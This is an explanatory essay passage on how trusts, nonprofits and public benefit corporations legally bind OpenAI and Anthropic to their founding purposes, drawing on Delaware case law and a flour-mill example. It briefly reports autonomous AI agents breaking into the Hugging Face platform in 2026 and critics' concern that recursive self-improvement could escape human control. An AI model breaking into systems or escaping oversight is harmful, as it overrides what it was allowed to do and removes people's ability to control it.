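# Legal control and founding purpose in trust and nonprofit ownership of AI developers

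## How control of a company can be separated from benefit and tied to a purpose

Under trust and nonprofit ownership, a body with a stated purpose, rather than the investors, holds the votes that decide who sits on a company's board. Two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use this arrangement. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company that makes ChatGPT, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both companies raise money from investors who want a return, and both have a founding purpose, written into their legal documents, of developing AI for the benefit of humanity. The arrangement is meant to hold the companies to that purpose even when doing so costs money.

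These legal tools are much older than AI, and an invented example shows them more clearly than either company does. A founder owns a flour mill that employs two hundred people in a country town. She is old, her children do not want the mill, and the most likely buyer would close it. So she divides the company's stock into one share that carries all the votes but no right to profits, and a thousand shares that carry all the profits but no votes. She sells the thousand shares to investors and gives the voting share to three trustees, under a deed with the words "so that it serves the town".

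### Votes without money

An ordinary share combines a vote in choosing the directors with a claim on the company's earnings. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, allows a company to separate the two. Under the Delaware Code's *Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights*, a corporation may issue classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers, as long as its certificate of incorporation (the founding document it files with the state, often called the charter) sets out the terms. The charter may also give one class the right to elect particular directors. Only the holders of that class may then vote on removing those directors without cause, under the Delaware Code's *Board of directors; powers; number, qualifications, terms and quorum*.

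In *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a share that carried a vote and almost no other rights. Two families each elected two of the four directors of Giant Food, a grocery company. To avoid a deadlock, they created one extra share in 1949, with a face value of $10, and issued it to the company's lawyer, Joseph Danzansky. The share elected a fifth director. It paid no dividends, and its holder would get back only the $10 if the company closed. Jacob Lehrman later sued, arguing among other things that Delaware's public policy forbade a vote without a real financial stake. The court held that the statute allows "stock having voting rights only, as well as stock having property rights only". The same reasoning would apply to the mill's voting share.

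Company insiders use the same freedom to keep control for themselves. The Delaware Court of Chancery explains in *Colon v. Bumble Inc* (2023) that they can issue non-voting stock to everyone else and keep control however small their economic stake becomes. Share classes separate control from benefit, but they do not tie control to a purpose. The mill's founder could have kept the voting share and done as she liked with it, so she needs the trust to create that tie.

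### How the trust ties the votes to a purpose

FindLaw's *Trust* defines a trust as a relationship in which one party holds legal title to property for the benefit of another. The settlor creates the trust and sets its terms. The trustee holds legal title, so outsiders see the trustee as the owner, but the trustee must use the property for the good of the beneficiary. In the example, the founder is the settlor and the three trustees hold title to the voting share. The mill's stock register lists their names, and only they can cast the vote. But they have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty, and may not treat the share as their own.

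The third role is hard to fill because "the town" is not a person. Traditionally a trust needed a named beneficiary so that somebody had the right to complain if the trustees misbehaved. Charitable trusts are a long-standing exception, with a public official to watch over them, but a mill that pays good wages and sells flour at a fair price may well not count as a charity. Delaware's statute on trusts for noncharitable purposes, which the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13* revised in August 2025, makes a trust valid if it has a declared purpose "not impossible of attainment", even when no identifiable person is its beneficiary. Lawyers call this a purpose trust. An "enforcer" takes the beneficiary's place, and the Court of Chancery appoints one if the trust's terms do not. The trustees may apply the property only to its intended use.

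Businesses already use purpose trusts much as the mill's founder does. The Oregon State Bar (2025) explains that a business using one of that state's stewardship trusts can benefit its community through decent wages, profit sharing, fair prices and gifts to charity. It reasons that because the people who make the business decisions do not gain directly when profits rise, they can attend to the long-term health of the company and to everyone who depends on it.

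### Nonprofit corporations and public benefit corporations

The founder could have given her voting share to a charitable nonprofit corporation instead. Trustees hold title to trust property themselves, under a duty, but a corporation is a legal person, so the nonprofit itself would own the share and its directors would decide how to vote it. The nonprofit would keep the share even if its directors changed. The Delaware Code defines a nonprofit nonstock corporation as one that issues no stock and gives nobody a right to share in its profits or receive distributions of its assets. It is a "charitable" one if it is exempt from tax under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code. Such a corporation may earn money, and may own a very profitable company, as long as the money goes toward its purpose.

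Charities and noncharitable purpose trusts also differ in who oversees them. The California Attorney General's *Guide for Charities* states that the Attorney General oversees charities, charitable trusts and others who hold charitable assets. If the mill's share belonged to a charity, the Attorney General could therefore ask what the charity was doing with it. The trustees of a noncharitable purpose trust answer instead to whoever the trust's terms or the court appoints to enforce it.

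Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company. The name is easily confused with California's "nonprofit public benefit corporations", which are ordinary charities. A PBC has stockholders and can pay them dividends, but its board must balance their financial interests against the interests of people whom the company materially affects and against a specific public benefit named in the charter. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* (2022), this balancing requirement replaces an ordinary Delaware corporation's ultimate focus on promoting stockholder value. If the mill company became a PBC whose stated benefit was "the prosperity of the town", its directors could keep the night shift running at some cost to the investors and cite the charter as their authority.

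Anthropic, itself a Delaware PBC, explained why it added trustees when it announced its trust in 2023. The PBC form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. In a standard company, stockholders elect directors and can remove or sue them, and directors often receive part of their pay in stock. All of this encourages directors to favor the stockholders' financial interests. A PBC board elected by investors is free to make decisions they dislike, but it has good reason to avoid doing so.

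Anthropic's case also rests on externalities, which are costs or benefits to people who took no part in a transaction. The mill's customers can refuse a bad price and its workers can bargain over wages, but a family downstream whose well it pollutes has no contract with the company and so no terms to refuse. Ordinary corporate accountability is less likely to protect such people as the effects on them grow, and Anthropic expects AI's externalities to be extremely large, from national security risks to great gains in health. It sees no conflict between profit and purpose in most day-to-day decisions and wants the trust for extreme cases, such as whether to evaluate a new model for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market.

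Parts of this account are open to doubt because Anthropic is describing its own arrangement. Even if directors should answer to someone besides investors, it does not follow that a small group of trustees will represent the public well. Anthropic itself called the trust an experiment and declined to recommend it to others. But the complaint about PBC status alone is legally sound, because that status changes what directors may consider and does not change who can remove them.

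### The two AI companies

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI able to do most of the work that people do, benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025, a recapitalization, or change in ownership structure, turned the for-profit into OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time. In terms of the mill, a charity holds the share that elects the board, but this charity also holds a large part of the money shares, 26% of the company when the recapitalization closed, so it benefits financially from the business it is supposed to restrain.

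Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is closer to the founder's deed. It is a purpose trust under Delaware law, and its trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company combines the pursuit of profit with its mission to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the three lawyers who helped design the trust, describes it as managed without a particular set of beneficiaries. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its revised prospectus gives the trust one special share with the power to elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That share carries no economic rights. Unlike the mill's trustees, the LTBT does not hold all the votes, since a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the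 vote on general stockholder matters.

### Three ways control and purpose part

Ten years later, the mill's founder has died and the trustees still hold the voting share. Her wish can fail in three ways.

The trustees may depart from the purpose. For example, a rival miller who wants to buy the business and close it might offer the trustees well-paid posts, and they might then elect directors who agree to the sale. Most departures would be less obvious. The trustees might keep re-electing a board that lays off a third of the workforce, because opposing it would mean an unpleasant year. Refusing to use their control against such a plan is as much a departure as a bad vote. It can also be hard to tell whether a departure has happened. The town's bakers benefit from cheap flour and the millhands from high wages, and a trustee who puts one group first may still be loyal to the purpose.

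A real dispute of this type arose at Giant Food, although Danzansky was not a trustee. The company had told investors that the extra share's only purpose was to prevent deadlock. In October 1964 Danzansky voted it for a resolution giving himself a fifteen-year executive contract at $67,600 a year, with options on 25,000 shares. The board elected him president the same day by three votes to two. Lehrman claimed that this broke the families' agreement and a fiduciary duty. The only question before the Delaware Supreme Court was whether the share was valid. The court ruled that it was, but did not decide the separate claim about whether Danzansky had used it properly.

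Loyal trustees may be unable to enforce their decisions. Their voting share lets them choose directors, but in a Delaware company the board manages or directs the business, and the board relies on a manager. Suppose the manager plans to move production to a distant port, and the trustees put in new directors, who dismiss her. The head miller and the sales staff say they will leave with her, and the bank refuses to renew the loan on the new machinery. Within a week the board rehires her and revives her plan. The trustees still have legal control, the formal right to decide, but they lack effective control, which also depends on money, information and people. Trustees need information even before a dispute begins. If they meet four times a year and read only what the manager sends them, they may not learn of the move until it is under way. Anthropic's trustees have a contractual right to request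 information from the company, though Morley and colleagues note that the company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidential information.

The arrangement can also fail if someone changes its terms. Suppose the investors would not buy the mill's money shares without an escape clause in the charter, which gives those shares votes if the holders of nine-tenths of them agree. Once they do, the trustees still hold their share and must still use it for the town, but without anyone disobeying the deed, it has become one vote among a thousand and one. Changing the deed itself could do as much damage, if someone had the power to replace "the town" with "the region" or "the customers".

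The law makes such arrangements harder to change. Under the Delaware Code, a class of stock votes separately on charter amendments that would harm its special rights, and the Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023) limits the ways anyone may alter a trust's purpose. But an arrangement can include a way to undo it, as the mill's charter does, and there may be good reasons to include one, since towns shrink and mills become obsolete. The terms that Anthropic described in 2023 allowed a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called these provisions a "failsafe" and defended them by saying that people rarely get such a structure right on the first try. For the town, such a provision is also a risk, because investors could use it to get out of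 the arrangement.

### The argument for such ownership

The case for putting a company under a trust or a nonprofit can be set out as an argument with five premises:

1. The purpose is definite enough to guide decisions.
2. The law binds the holders of control to that purpose.
3. The holders can use their control in practice.
4. Someone can and will enforce the holders' duty.
5. Those whom the arrangement restrains cannot rewrite it.

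If all five hold, the company will serve its purpose.

A definite purpose, a binding duty and a willing enforcer all help keep trustees from departing from the founder's purpose. Without a definite purpose, nobody can tell whether the trustees have strayed. Without a binding duty, the founder's words are only a request, and without a willing enforcer, the trustees can ignore the duty without consequence. The premise about practical control addresses what happened in the week when the manager came back. The premise about rewriting addresses the investors' escape clause. The danger there is that the people restrained by the terms can change them. The premise does not rule out all change, since a court or a loyal body of trustees might sensibly adjust the terms when the town has changed.

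The argument needs every premise. A mill with faithful trustees, a watchful enforcer and an unalterable deed will still close if the manager wants to close it and the trustees cannot stop him. The mill may also stay open when none of the premises is true, perhaps because the manager grew up in the town and is fond of it, but then the founder's legal arrangements are not what kept it open. Serving a purpose also does not guarantee achieving it, since a faithfully run mill can go bankrupt. The next five sections test the premises in order.

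## What counts as the founding purpose

The argument's first premise is that the purpose is definite enough to guide decisions. Testing it requires knowing which words state the purpose. The people who run OpenAI and Anthropic have described the companies' purposes in state filings, tax returns, a public charter and private email, and the descriptions differ. Only some have legal force, and those that do bind different people.

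### Which statements bind, and whom

The certificate of incorporation binds the corporation and its directors, who have no authority to act against it. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter against OpenAI's first plan to restructure, explains that courts in Delaware and California read the certificate much as they read a contract. A Delaware court gives the words their plain meaning and looks at outside evidence, such as letters and speeches, only if the words are ambiguous. A California court considers outside evidence more readily, whenever the words could reasonably have the meaning that the evidence supports.

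A purpose clause binds a charity's directors more strictly than a PBC's, because a PBC's directors have to balance the purpose against other interests. The letter cites *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a foundation with a limited charitable purpose have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets.

Anthropic has a trust agreement as well as a certificate. The agreement binds the trustees, and the certificate binds the directors.

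A charity describes its purpose to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) when it applies for tax exemption. It describes its mission again every year on Form 990, a public return that an officer signs under penalty of perjury. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, notes that the IRS can use the mission line to judge whether an organization still deserves its exemption. A charity that strays from its mission line therefore risks its tax status. But changing that line does not amend the certificate or alter the directors' duties.

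The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, is not part of the certificate either. By itself it is a public promise, which a court could use as evidence if it found the certificate ambiguous. Contracts can give it more force. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it announced that all investors and employees signed agreements putting the company's obligation to the Charter ahead of their financial stakes. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement under which the state did not object to the recapitalization, requires less. The PBC must publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out the mission, but the directors' duty is to the mission in the certificate.

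A charity must keep its promises to donors and spend each gift on the purpose for which it received the money. OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations as a nonprofit, according to Hedley and colleagues. Its first bylaws gave it "complete control and discretion" over contributions unless its board resolved otherwise, which made it hard for any one donor to claim that a gift carried a special condition. Elon Musk, a co-founder, later brought contract and trust claims over the founding promises.

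Founders' private intentions have the least force. In a May 2015 email, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, imagined a project in which "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit". That sentence is not legally binding, and a Delaware court would consider it only if it first found the certificate unclear.

### OpenAI's wording since 2015

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on December 8, 2015, and attached a copy to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it sent to California's attorney general. The corporation's specific purpose was "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The technology would benefit the public, and OpenAI would seek to open-source it (publish it for anyone to use) "when applicable". The certificate irrevocably dedicated the corporation's property to these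 purposes and barred any director, officer or private person from benefiting from its income or assets. It did not mention safety or artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Three days later, OpenAI (2015) used different wording in its public announcement. It said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to earn a financial return. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that OpenAI used the same language in its application for tax exemption. OpenAI applied on September 1, 2016, and the IRS approved the exemption on November 3.

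The Charter of 2018 introduced the present wording of OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI added that it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve this. It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. People now call this promise the stop-and-assist clause. On April 23, 2020, OpenAI filed an amended certificate that made the Charter's mission its legal purpose, but the stop-and-assist promise remained only in the Charter.

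The mission line in the tax returns changed more often. Willison extracted it from each return for 2016 through 2024 and compared the versions.

| Return for | Mission line |
|---|---|
| 2016 | To advance digital intelligence for humanity "as a whole", help the world build safe AI, and share plans openly |
| 2018 | Drops the sentences about working as part of a larger community and sharing plans |
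| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself build "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and deploy safe AI responsibly |
| 2022 | Adds a word, so that the AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2023 | No change |
| 2024 | One sentence replaces the rest: to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

That makes five changes, although Fortune (2026) counts six. The 2023 return, which Altman signed in November 2024, was the last to contain "safely" and the last to describe the mission as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Alnoor Ebrahim, writing for The Fletcher School at Tufts University, reads the deletions as a signal that OpenAI ranks profit above the safety of its products, though he notes that the company's website still mentions safety.

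Deleting "safely" had little legal effect. The word had been in the line for only two years, and the new sentence repeats the core of the purpose clause that OpenAI adopted in 2020. OpenAI's binding safety obligations became stricter in October 2025, when it agreed with California that the PBC's board must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. The deletions are better evidence of what OpenAI's leaders wanted to stress. Dropping the phrase about financial return is at least as informative as dropping "safely", since OpenAI was then trying to offer investors conventional stock.

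OpenAI (2025) argued in its letter to California's attorney general that its mission had remained its "North Star" while its structure evolved. That is accurate for the certificate from 2020 onward but less accurate for the whole period since 2015, because the original purpose of funding research and open-sourcing the results differs from ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. The recapitalization left the nonprofit's mission in place and gave the PBC an identical one.

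### Anthropic's wording since 2021

A PBC files no Form 990, so there are fewer public records of Anthropic's stated purpose. Willison (2026) also published the wording of Anthropic's certificates of incorporation, which Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, obtained from Delaware. In 2021 Anthropic's stated public benefit was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Every later version up to 2024 ended instead with "for the long term benefit of humanity".

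The new ending is shorter but harder to apply. Under the old one, people could at least ask whether a product had improved culture or technology. A board that must look to the long term can justify either a sacrifice or a harm today by pointing to gains decades away.

Anthropic kept the idea when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the 318-page prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times and warns that Anthropic cannot assure investors of achieving it. Such warnings are ordinary in a prospectus, and this one does not release the directors from the certificate. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors would have to follow the provisions on public benefit even if the trust's special share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission.

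### Three opposite decisions

Suppose a company with Anthropic's clause has finished training a powerful model. The model can design promising drugs in days, and it can also find weaknesses in the software that runs hospitals and power grids. Three of the company's directors each want something different.

One director wants to release the model now, because patients are dying of diseases it could help treat and a rival with weaker safeguards will release something similar within months. Another wants to wait a year so that hospitals and utilities can repair their software first. The drugs would arrive later, but a collapsed power grid could kill people who would never have needed them. The third wants to stop developing such models and only keep the existing ones running, because each model makes the next one easier to build and nobody knows how to control later ones.

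All three can sincerely say that they are acting for the long-term benefit of humanity. Much of their disagreement is about facts that the clause doesn't address, such as how soon the rival will move and how fast the utilities can make repairs. They may also disagree about values. "Long-term" implies that people not yet born count, but the clause doesn't specify how to weigh a patient's life this year against a small risk to everyone later. The clause therefore rules out none of the three decisions.

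The rest of the clause rules out a little more. A board that released the model without testing it for obvious dangers would not be developing AI "responsibly". The third director would have to argue that maintaining old models is enough to "develop" AI. Stopping for good is the decision that fits Anthropic's clause worst. It fits OpenAI's better, since a company might ensure that AGI benefits humanity by leaving the work to someone else, and the Charter commits OpenAI to do so in one situation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2019, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." In its tax returns for 2021 through 2023, however, OpenAI described its mission as building AGI.

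A broad purpose does exclude some reasons for a decision. If the first director admitted that release would do more harm than good but wanted the revenue before the end of the quarter, a charity could not lawfully agree. A PBC's directors could consider the revenue as long as they also considered the harm. Under OpenAI's agreement with California, its PBC board could not consider the revenue at all if the decision concerned safety. But a director who wants the money can nearly always add that it will pay for safety research, so a rule about reasons mostly affects directors who are careless about what they put in writing.

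A court can check compliance with the ban on private benefit in OpenAI's 2015 certificate by examining the accounts to see whether a director took the charity's money. Similarly, if the mill's founder had written "employ at least 150 people in the town" instead of "serve the town", her trustees could have checked compliance against the payroll.

A vague purpose is still useful because it permits directors to refuse money. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Musk's purchase of Twitter. In his view, the offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other factors. But such a purpose doesn't require directors to refuse,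 and Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

### A change of purpose and a change of policy

A company can also change its conduct without changing its purpose. The board or the managers adopt policies as ways of pursuing the purpose, and they can replace a policy without amending the certificate. If the company could have lawfully adopted the new policy at its founding, under the same purpose clause, then only policy has changed. The change may still be a departure from the purpose if those in control know that the new policy works against the purpose or adopt it for a reason that the purpose excludes.

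Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out how the company will manage risks as its models become more capable. It used to commit Anthropic to pausing development, on its own if necessary, when the company lacked adequate safety measures, but Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026.

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published "MisAnthropic", a statement against the company. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, as well as people who want AI to advance faster and people who want it to slow down. Their main charge concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes the statement's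 complaint that Anthropic warns this could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". The signatories also accuse the company of undercutting its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, added that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public and boast to investors of a "competitive advantage" in private. The prospectus supports part of this criticism, as Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

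Anthropic has a serious argument against pausing alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but thinks slowing the most advanced development is worthwhile only if the whole industry does it. On his reading, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to speed up its own research. The reasoning is that a company that stops alone falls behind while the dangerous work continues elsewhere, under people who may be less careful. It then has less money for safety research and less influence over rules for everyone. Anthropic summarized this argument as "you can't do safety from second place", a comment its critics hold against it.

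Anthropic also disputes this account of its character. In late October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI published a list of complaints, including the dropped commitment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with his own list, which Mowshowitz summarizes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The list includes supporting California's AI safety law, delaying the Mythos model, aggressively filtering biological information, refusing to sell to companies based in China, fighting the Defense Department over limits on military use, and giving 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a great deal through these decisions, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. Tahiti Infos (2026) reports that on November 25 Amodei conceded that recursive self-improvement may need limits and that letting Claude do it alone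 would not be safe. He did not say where the limit should be.

Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for its principles, but it does not settle whether the company was right to drop its commitment to pause. That depends on what other developers and governments would do if Anthropic stopped. If they would carry on as before, pausing alone would achieve little. If a pause by a leading company would frighten governments into acting, or if Anthropic's speed is part of what drives the others, then the commitment was valuable, and Anthropic gave it up just as keeping it began to require a larger sacrifice.

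By the test above, February's decision was a change of policy. Under the public benefit clause, a company may promise a unilateral pause or never promise one. The critics' strongest claim is therefore that Anthropic has departed from an unchanged purpose, but the clause is too vague to show whether they are right. The old commitment was more specific. An outsider with access to the company could have assessed whether the safeguards were adequate and whether training had stopped, which is far easier than judging what benefits humanity in the long term. Yet Anthropic could revise the policy much more easily than its certificate. Similarly, OpenAI makes a fairly specific promise to stop and assist in a Charter that it must publish, while the mission in its certificate is much vaguer.

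### Do different structures produce different conduct?

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026), a study for the AI Now Institute, compares how the legal structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correspond to the companies' conduct. Google, unlike the other two, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. All three profess nearly the same mission of benefiting humanity, so differences in their conduct might show whether legal structure matters. OpenAI has also changed its structure, which allows a further comparison over time.

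Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, finds that the companies all maintain that AI is too important to leave to purely corporate incentives, but all end up resolving tensions "in favor of financial interest". Lévesque attributes this to the cost of building AI, which forces every developer to keep raising money. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

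This is a problem for the argument for trust and nonprofit ownership. Google's mission statement gives no outside body control over the company, and if Google behaves much like the other two, their special arrangements have not yet made much difference. But three companies in one expensive industry are a small sample, and the finding rests on judgments about which decisions the mission called for, which are contestable when the purposes are this broad. The conclusion also seems too sweeping. Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese companies and its fight with the Defense Department are hard to explain by financial interest, unless one counts the reputation they earned.

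### The case for broad words

Founders have a good reason to define a purpose broadly when they cannot foresee the technology. In a May 2025 letter quoted by Lawfare, Altman wrote of 2015, "We did not really know how AGI was going to get built, or used." OpenAI, in explaining why its structure had to change, recalls that its researchers then expected progress to come from key ideas and thought large computing clusters less important. OpenAI had no products or revenue at the time. By 2019 it was planning to spend billions of dollars on computing.

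The 2015 certificate shows how specific wording can become outdated. In it, OpenAI committed to try to open-source its technology "when applicable," which left room to hold some of it back. A strict duty to publish everything would by now require OpenAI to give away systems like the autonomous agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, a case for which few people in 2015 could have drafted a sensible rule.

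This reply justifies a broad aim, but not leaving out narrow duties that need no forecast. The ban on private benefit is as clear today as it was in 2015. OpenAI's agreement with California requires the PBC to report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, a duty that will make sense however AI develops. Anthropic could likewise have written a procedure for pausing into its certificate, such as a vote by directors with no financial stake, without predicting what would trigger it.

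The first premise therefore holds only in part. Both companies' purposes are definite enough to show that a board is in the wrong if it enriches itself or openly disregards the public, but they don't settle whether to release a model, delay it or stop. Within those limits, the purpose will mean whatever the directors and trustees honestly take it to mean, so the legal standards for how they reach that judgment matter a great deal.

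## What trustees and directors owe to the purpose

A fiduciary who holds control owes at least two duties. The duty of care requires gathering and considering the relevant information before deciding. The duty of loyalty requires putting the people or purpose served ahead of personal interests. Some courts also recognize a duty of obedience, which requires a charity's directors to stay faithful to its stated purpose. The argument's second premise is that duties like these bind the holders of control to the founding purpose. How tightly they bind depends on the kind of holder and on how closely a judge will examine the decision.

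### Trustees, charity directors and company directors

Trustees face stricter rules than corporate directors, as Gesell (1974) explained in *Stern v. Lucy Webb Hayes National Training School for Deaconesses & Missionaries*, a ruling on a hospital in Washington, D.C. A trustee is liable for simple negligence (ordinary carelessness), while a director is often liable only for gross negligence. A trustee may not delegate investment decisions even to a committee of fellow trustees, but a director may delegate them and supervise. Gesell thought the standards of care might differ only because directors have more to manage, since a traditional trustee is often responsible only for a fund.

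Trust law also comes close to banning self-dealing, in which a trustee does business with the trust. Walsh (1991) explained in *Oberly v. Kirby* that a Delaware court will uphold such a deal against a beneficiary's challenge only if the trustee shows that it was fair and that the beneficiaries agreed to it after full disclosure. A court can also approve a deal on behalf of beneficiaries who cannot legally consent. A trust's terms can often relax these default rules.

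Strict rules on care and self-dealing do not narrow a broad purpose. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's trustees must consider profit, the mission, and the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. They therefore have to weigh these interests against each other, much as the company's directors do.

Directors of a charitable corporation mostly answer to corporate standards of care and loyalty, but they serve a charitable purpose. In New York, Fried (1999), in *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer*, described their duty of obedience as faithfulness to the corporation's "purposes and goals", because a nonprofit exists to carry on particular activities rather than to make money as a business does. Delaware's Supreme Court reached a similar position in *Oberly* without using the word "obedience". Because directors have a special duty to advance the charity's goals,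 they have no authority to take any action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals.

An ordinary company's directors must try to increase its long-term value for the benefit of its stockholders. Laster (2024), dismissing a suit against Meta's directors, specified that this means the stockholders of the company itself. Directors may consider other people's interests only when this serves that goal. If the flour mill were an ordinary company, its directors could stop polluting the river to avoid lawsuits or keep customers' goodwill. They could not do it purely for the family downstream if they expected the stockholders never to recover the cost.

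### Why harm to the purpose may not be a breach

Delaware courts distinguish the standard of conduct, what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, the test a judge applies afterward. *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (Cook, 2026), a Delaware Court of Chancery ruling, sets out three such tests.

Judges usually review directors' decisions under the business judgment rule. They presume that the directors acted properly, and anyone who accuses the directors of carelessness must show gross negligence, which in corporate law means something close to recklessness. Judges apply enhanced scrutiny in some situations, such as a sale of control, where even honest directors may unknowingly lean toward an outcome. They then check whether the decision fell within a range of reasonable ones. The strictest test, entire fairness, typically applies when the people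 deciding have a conflict of interest. They must prove that both the process and the price were fair.

A director can therefore fall short of the duty without a court finding a breach. Suppose the mill's directors read one consultant's report, discuss it for an afternoon and stop making bread flour. Within a year the report turns out to be wrong and three of the town's bakeries have closed. More careful directors would have talked to the bakers first. A judge would probably still dismiss a lawsuit, because the directors read the report, discussed it and had nothing to gain personally. A company's charter may also protect directors from paying damages for careless decisions, in which case a claim for money has to allege disloyalty or bad faith.

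Walsh applied the same restraint to charities, writing that a court "cannot second-guess the wisdom" of their directors' facially valid decisions. The usual justification is that directors know the organization better than a judge does, and that few people would serve on a board if they had to pay for every honest mistake.

### Three charities in court

The hospital in *Stern*, Sibley Memorial, was a nonprofit corporation, so the people it called trustees were legally directors. In 1960 its board created finance and investment committees, but neither met until 1971. The treasurer handled the investments almost alone and left much of the money in accounts that paid little or no interest. One checking account that paid no interest usually held more than $250,000 and once held nearly $1 million. Several of the hospital's directors also held positions at the banks that benefited. Patients sued,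 alleging a conspiracy to enrich the banks.

Gesell found no conspiracy, but he ruled that all five defendants had breached their duties. They had failed to supervise the treasurer, and each had at some point approved business with an institution he had ties to. Gesell applied the more lenient corporate standard because directors of a large charity run an ongoing business. That standard still requires directors who delegate a task to read the resulting reports.

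He awarded no damages and removed nobody from the board, because the defendants were a small minority of a board that had failed as a whole, none had profited personally, and the hospital had cared for its patients well. He ordered the board to adopt a written investment policy and to disclose its dealings with directors' banks for five years. He also required every new director to read his opinion.

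*Oberly v. Kirby* concerned the F. M. Kirby Foundation, which a founder of five-and-dime stores set up in 1931. The foundation's members elected its directors. Its certificate required at least three members, but the founder's grandson Fred was the only member for eleven years. In 1984 he secretly made his wife and four children members, and in 1986 they voted his three siblings off the board. The siblings sued. Delaware's attorney general joined them and also challenged the foundation's 1985 swap of its stock in Alleghany, a company Fred chaired, for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. All four of the foundation's directors had large holdings of Alleghany stock.

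The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for Fred on both matters. He had violated the certificate by leaving places empty but had since filled them. He had treated his siblings badly, but his duty was to the foundation, whose assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million while he ran it. A tax rule required the foundation to sell most of its Alleghany stock by 1986, and any other buyer would probably have demanded a discount. In the swap, the foundation's lawyer bargained for more than a month and got the full market price.

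The attorney general had asked the court to apply trust law, which nearly bans self-dealing. The court refused because the founder had chosen to create a corporation, and with it more flexible rules. By the same reasoning, a founder who gives control to a nonprofit corporation, as OpenAI's founders did, starts with looser rules on conflicts of interest than one who gives it to trustees.

Sibley's directors neglected its money and Fred Kirby schemed for control, but neither charity gave up its work. In 1999 the board of the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital tried to give up the hospital's work. The hospital dated from 1869, and its certificate described it as a hospital for short-term illnesses, plastic surgery and diseases of the eye, ear, nose and throat, with a school for training specialists. The board agreed to sell the buildings to a cancer center and a property developer for $41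 million, and planned to close the hospital and spend most of the money on clinics in poorer parts of New York.

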